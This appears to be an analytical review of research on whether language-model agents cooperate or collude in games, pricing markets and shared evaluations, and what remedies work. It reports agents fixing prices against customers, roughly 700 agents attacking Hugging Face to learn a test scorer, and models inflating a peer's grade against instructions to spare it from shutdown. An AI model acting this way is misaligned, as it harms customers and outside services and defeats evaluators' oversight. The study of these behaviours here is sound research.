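Agents that run on the same model may tend to make the same choices. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether this similarity alone could lead them to cooperate. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma both plan to cooperate, and one considers defecting. Let b be the chance that the other would then defect too. Defecting earns 1 if the other also defects and 3 if not, an average of 3 − 2b. Cooperating earns 2, so the player should keep cooperating if b is at least one half.

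This reasoning is controversial. One player's choice does not cause the other's, so a player that considers only the effects of its choice will defect, however similar the two are. Kundu and colleagues note that philosophers mostly treated the argument as a curiosity when it concerned people or firms. It is more relevant to AI agents, because two of them may use exactly the same system to decide.

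The researchers told nine models that their similarity to the other player was between 0% and 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, cooperated more as the number rose, and always cooperated once it reached a level between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, and never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own gain and rarely about the common good, so they seem to have cooperated because they expected to benefit.

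The researchers tried several tests to measure similarity, including moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires and a very hard exam. For comparison, they told the models that the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that such a score is meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%.

The method of measurement made a large difference when the models played one another:

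| Basis of the similarity score | Share of the possible gain, score from matching answers | Share of the possible gain, score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | 73% | 73% |
| Very hard exam | 2% | 62% |

The models' exam answers rarely matched, and the models defected when they learned this. But when each model read the other's answers and explanations and judged their similarity, it usually concluded that they were very similar. This judgement varied more with which model was judging than with which model was being judged. The cooperation depended on a mistaken belief, so it could end as soon as a model examined the score more closely, or a dishonest agent could exploit it by claiming to be similar.

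Groups that form this way would probably divide by model family. Agents on one company's model could cooperate with each other without a contract and defect against others, which would split a shared platform into blocs. A safety regime that relied on similarity would therefore protect members from one another but leave outsiders exposed. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents may collude against users or all fail in the same way at once.

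### More than two agents

Cooperation was harder for the models to sustain in larger groups. In theory, full cooperation is the only stable outcome in both the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player game if similarity is above one half, but Kundu and colleagues found that the models cooperated much less in the three-player game. They also derive a general limit on how much worse a stable outcome can be than the best common choice. At 90% similarity, the limit is 10% of the range of possible payoffs for two players and 34% for five, because each player has to expect all the others to follow.

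The common-pool game was also among the hardest for the models that could propose a mediator. In the simplest two-player games, more than 80% of their proposals made it worthwhile for everybody to hand over the decision to the mediator. The share was about 22 percentage points lower in the common-pool game. The players voted on which proposal to adopt, so they could pass over a bad one, but a group of weaker models might not have had a good one to choose.

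When Guo and colleagues increased the number of agents from four to ten, the share of stable groupings fell from 82% to 57%, and the agents took 28 rounds to settle instead of 7. The average group grew only from 1.9 members to 2.4, so adding agents produced more small groups rather than one large coalition.

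## Do AI agents collude when they share a market or a test?

Collusion is coordination that benefits a group at the expense of those it should compete with, serve or answer to, as when sellers fix prices. Three agents that divide up a research task for one employer are working as a team, but three agents that work for rival shops and divide up the customers are colluding, even if the two groups' messages look much the same.

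### How researchers measure collusion

Economists usually start with two benchmark prices. At the competitive price, no seller gains by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is what one owner of all the shops would charge. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulates a market of four sellers whose products cost 1 each to make. The competitive price is 1.33, which earns each seller 0.08 per period, and the monopoly price is 2.05, which earns each 0.20. The collusion index is

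(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means that sellers earn no more than they would under competition, and 1 means that they earn as much as a perfect cartel. A low index can be misleading, because sellers also lose profit when they charge more than the monopoly price, and their customers are then even worse off than at that price. Lee therefore reports prices as well.

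High prices may also come from agents that never tried lower ones, so researchers check whether sellers punish a rival for undercutting them. In Lee's market, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others charge 2.05 earns 0.34 instead of 0.20. If the others respond by competing forever, it earns 0.08 from then on. This threat holds the cartel together if each seller values profit in the next period at least 54% as much as profit now. If rivals have only a 50% chance of detecting the cut, the required figure rises to about 70%, according to a formula in Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. A cartel, like a pact on the pace of AI development, is easier to sustain when members can see what the others do.

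Agents' messages and written plans can show intent, but the reasons a language model gives may not be what produced its choice. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) describe their findings as prices above the competitive level rather than "algorithmic collusion", because collusion has a specific legal meaning.

### Pricing agents before 2025

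Calvano and colleagues (2020) had two programs set prices against each other using Q-learning, a method that updates estimates of what each action will earn. The programs could not communicate, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other did too, and both later returned to the high price. Learning this behavior took a very long time. Keppo and colleagues, who trained similar programs, considered training finished only when the programs' preferred prices had not changed for 100,000 periods. Other economists showed that some apparent collusion occurs because the programs explore too little.

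There is also evidence from a real market. Lee reports that Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Fish and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices, telling each to maximise long-run profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that the experiment had two sellers and 300 periods, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. Both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher under the prompt that stressed avoiding anything that would hurt profits than under the one that encouraged exploration and mentioned that a lower price sells more.

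To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing worry about a price war, and the agent then charged more. Agents also tended to raise and lower their prices when a rival did, which fits a cartel that punishes undercutting. Fear of retaliation seems to have kept prices high.

Lin and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Two firms each sold two products, and each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. This saves production costs but leaves customers with one seller for each product.

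### An auction in which agents could talk

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulated auction with three buyers and three sellers over eight rounds. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own profit and let it choose whether to send messages. They tested 13 models, the newest from July 2025. Sellers used the messages to propose minimum prices and take turns winning the best trades.

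OpenAI's o3 model then read the game logs and scored the illegality of the agents' conduct out of ten. The share of games with a score of seven or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. It was 51% for o3, which was both a player and the judge.

These scores measure how often sellers tried to fix prices, but not how much buyers lost, because the study does not compare prices with the competitive level. It also does not measure how often sellers broke their agreements, though some messages suggest they had trouble keeping them. One Claude Opus 4 seller complained, "We need firmer commitment to 85+ asks" (asks are asking prices). When sellers could not message one another, some made deals with a buyer instead. The researchers left testing a ban on price-fixing for future work.

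### Adding sellers and changing what they know

Keppo and colleagues ran two copies of an open-source DeepSeek model as rival sellers. The agents did not know how demand worked and could not communicate, but they could see each other's past prices. Each version of the experiment had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. When the researchers prompted both agents to value future profit, prices settled 22% above the competitive level. When they prompted both to care only about the present, prices settled at the competitive level.

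Collusion was weaker when the sellers differed. With one patient and one impatient seller, prices were 10% above the competitive level. When both sellers were patient but only one could see its rival's prices, they were 7% above it. In one typical run, the uninformed seller held its price at 1.60, while the informed one first tried to raise prices and then settled at 1.55 to take its rival's customers. Undercutting was profitable, and the uninformed seller could not respond because it could not see the lower price.

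Keppo and colleagues also report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. They compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but that price falls as sellers join. Their demand formula gives a different benchmark for each group size:

| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price above competitive level |
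|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51* | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

*The lowest price in the last period, averaged over runs, because prices never settled.

By this measure, three sellers reached the full monopoly price, and four kept about the same markup as two. Five sellers never agreed on a price, but their customers still paid more than they would have under competition. Adding sellers made collusion harder, but by less than the published percentages suggest.

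An instruction not to collude lowered the prices of two patient sellers run by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, which left them almost no profit. But two impatient sellers also priced 29% below that level without the instruction, although they would have earned more by charging more. The model's prices in this market are therefore a poor guide to whether the instruction restored normal competition. Keppo and colleagues add that companies may have no reason to include such an instruction, and that a regulator may be unable to check that they did.

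### Markets with different models

Most of these experiments used identical agents, while real competitors may buy their pricing tools from different companies. Lee tested the cheapest models from four companies in every even mixture of four sellers, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each. The agents could not communicate. These are eight of the 11 combinations:

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
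|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers earned little because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, which left customers worse off than they would have been under a cartel. Among the other sellers, the level of collusion depended mostly on whether Gemini was present. Gemini opened with the highest price and stopped cutting it early, and its rivals often settled near that price.

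A member could gain by undercutting these silent cartels, and some did. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 on average and the Gemini sellers 1.85. This small difference gave each DeepSeek seller a profit advantage equal to 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. The Gemini sellers mostly tolerated this. After the first 30 periods across all of Lee's markets, Gemini cut its price only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut it, and Claude did so 18% of the time. The result resembles the 1983 model of price cartels, in which firms that keep the price up earn less than the outside firms that benefit from it.

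Bichler and colleagues studied a harsher market, in which customers buy only from the cheapest seller. Agents that saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Other agents received summaries of their own past profits and chose a range of prices for 25 periods at a time. When these agents competed with one another, prices fell towards the competitive level. What a company lets its agent see and how often the agent acts can therefore matter as much as which model the company buys.

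### Why agents under one test may share an interest

Agents that take the same test can gain by working together against the people who set it, even though they do not compete for customers. Suppose one program scores 100 agents on separate tasks. Each agent would gain 1 point from knowing how the program works, but the agent that found out would lose 20 points doing the work. The group would gain a net 80 points. The finder would lose nothing more by sharing the answer, as long as one agent's higher score did not lower another's. If only the ten best agents passed, sharing would help the finder's rivals.

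A shared interest alone does not make agents act as a group, however. Doing the work would lower an agent's score by 19 points, so an agent that cared only about its own score would wait for another to do it, as developers may wait for a rival to pay for safety research. Agents would also need to spread the loss, care about the group's result, or expect agents like themselves to do their part.

A group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while under evaluation. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), puts the group at about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. In their reasoning, the agents most often wrote that they wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. That aim set them against the people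 they answered to, so the group fits the definition of collusion, although each agent also expected to improve its own result.

A test can also depend on agents judging one another. In spring 2026 Potter and colleagues had models evaluate another AI agent, or look after its files, when that agent faced being shut down. Some models disobeyed their instructions in order to protect it, for instance by inflating its grade. They did so more often when records showed that the two had worked well together. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting other agents.

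*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a separate replication with five models, found the same direction of effect in most scenarios. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation, and four models protected the human about as much as the AI. The protection therefore seems to come from a broader reluctance to harm a colleague rather than from loyalty among AI systems.

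Most of this shielding was also deliberate, at least in Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the cases where it shielded its peer, its written reasoning mentioned a conflict with its instructions and included a justification. Another language model classified these cases, and the caution about stated reasons applies here too.

### Stable coalitions or copies of one model?

Copies of one model can behave like a cartel simply because they respond to the same prompt in the same way. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, and the agents described this as a stable cooperative outcome. Each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, so a cartel acting in its members' interests would have lowered the price.

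Similarity between models doesn't fully explain collusion, though. Half of the all-DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after the sellers repeatedly undercut one another by one cent, while the other half settled higher. The most collusive market combined Gemini with Claude.

Calvano's programs came closest to internal stability, because if one seller cut its price, the other was likely to respond. Many of Lee's markets were not internally stable, since a seller could undercut the others by a few cents and keep the extra profit. Prices stayed high because most agents had stopped adjusting them. After the first 30 periods, Claude sellers changed their price in only 3% of periods and Gemini sellers in 8%. An agent that kept looking for a better price could have taken much more profit from the others.

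The Hugging Face group was close to a group of copies, since one internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the attack. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. Yet about 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join, so running on the same model did not make them all act alike. The numbers alone don't show whether those 500 refused or had no reason or opportunity to take part, or whether the other 700 would have stayed if leaving had been rewarded. An experiment could test this by rewarding some members for reporting the group, or by replacing some of them with other models.

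The models that shielded another agent received nothing in return during the experiment. There was no bargain for either side to break, so they were not in a coalition in the sense the theory requires.

### Do the remedies work?

Mixing models is the remedy with the most evidence, but the results are inconsistent. Lee's mixed markets had an average collusion index of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one seller of each model was clearly less collusive than the single-model average. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose results Lee summarises, found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

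In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, a large and a small version of the same model family kept prices 21% above the competitive level, almost as high as two large versions did. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, prices never settled and ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. The outcome seems to depend on whether the agents respond to one another's prices in compatible ways, which a regulator can't tell from the names of the companies that made them.

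The evidence is stronger for changing what agents earn. Garra tested three remedies on two sellers running DeepSeek-V3.1. With the prompt that stressed protecting profits, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, although only about 5% exceeded the monopoly price. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Charging sellers for expected damages, which grow with the size of the overcharge, brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that priced at random pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for that market.

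Damages require a regulator that can estimate the competitive price, and no real business would choose its prices at random. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found that penalties work better than warnings, since outside enforcement reduced collusion and a ban in the prompt did not. Penalties should also reach sellers that follow a high price. In Lee's markets, the model that raised the price earned less than the models that undercut it, so punishing only the leader would miss most of the profit.

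Separate incentives could help in tests too, if no agent benefits from another's better score. Scoring agents against one another would discourage sharing, but it would also give each agent a reason to sabotage the others. None of these studies tested this.

The evidence for independent scoring is only indirect. Models shielded good partners more often, so a scorer that has never worked with the agent should be less biased. Some bias would remain, because the replication found that models favoured other agents whatever their past relationship. Choosing a scorer from a different model family may not help much, since models protected people as readily as other AI systems. Where a task allows it, a fixed check that does not rely on a model's judgement would avoid this favouritism, though agents could still share an interest in learning how the check works.
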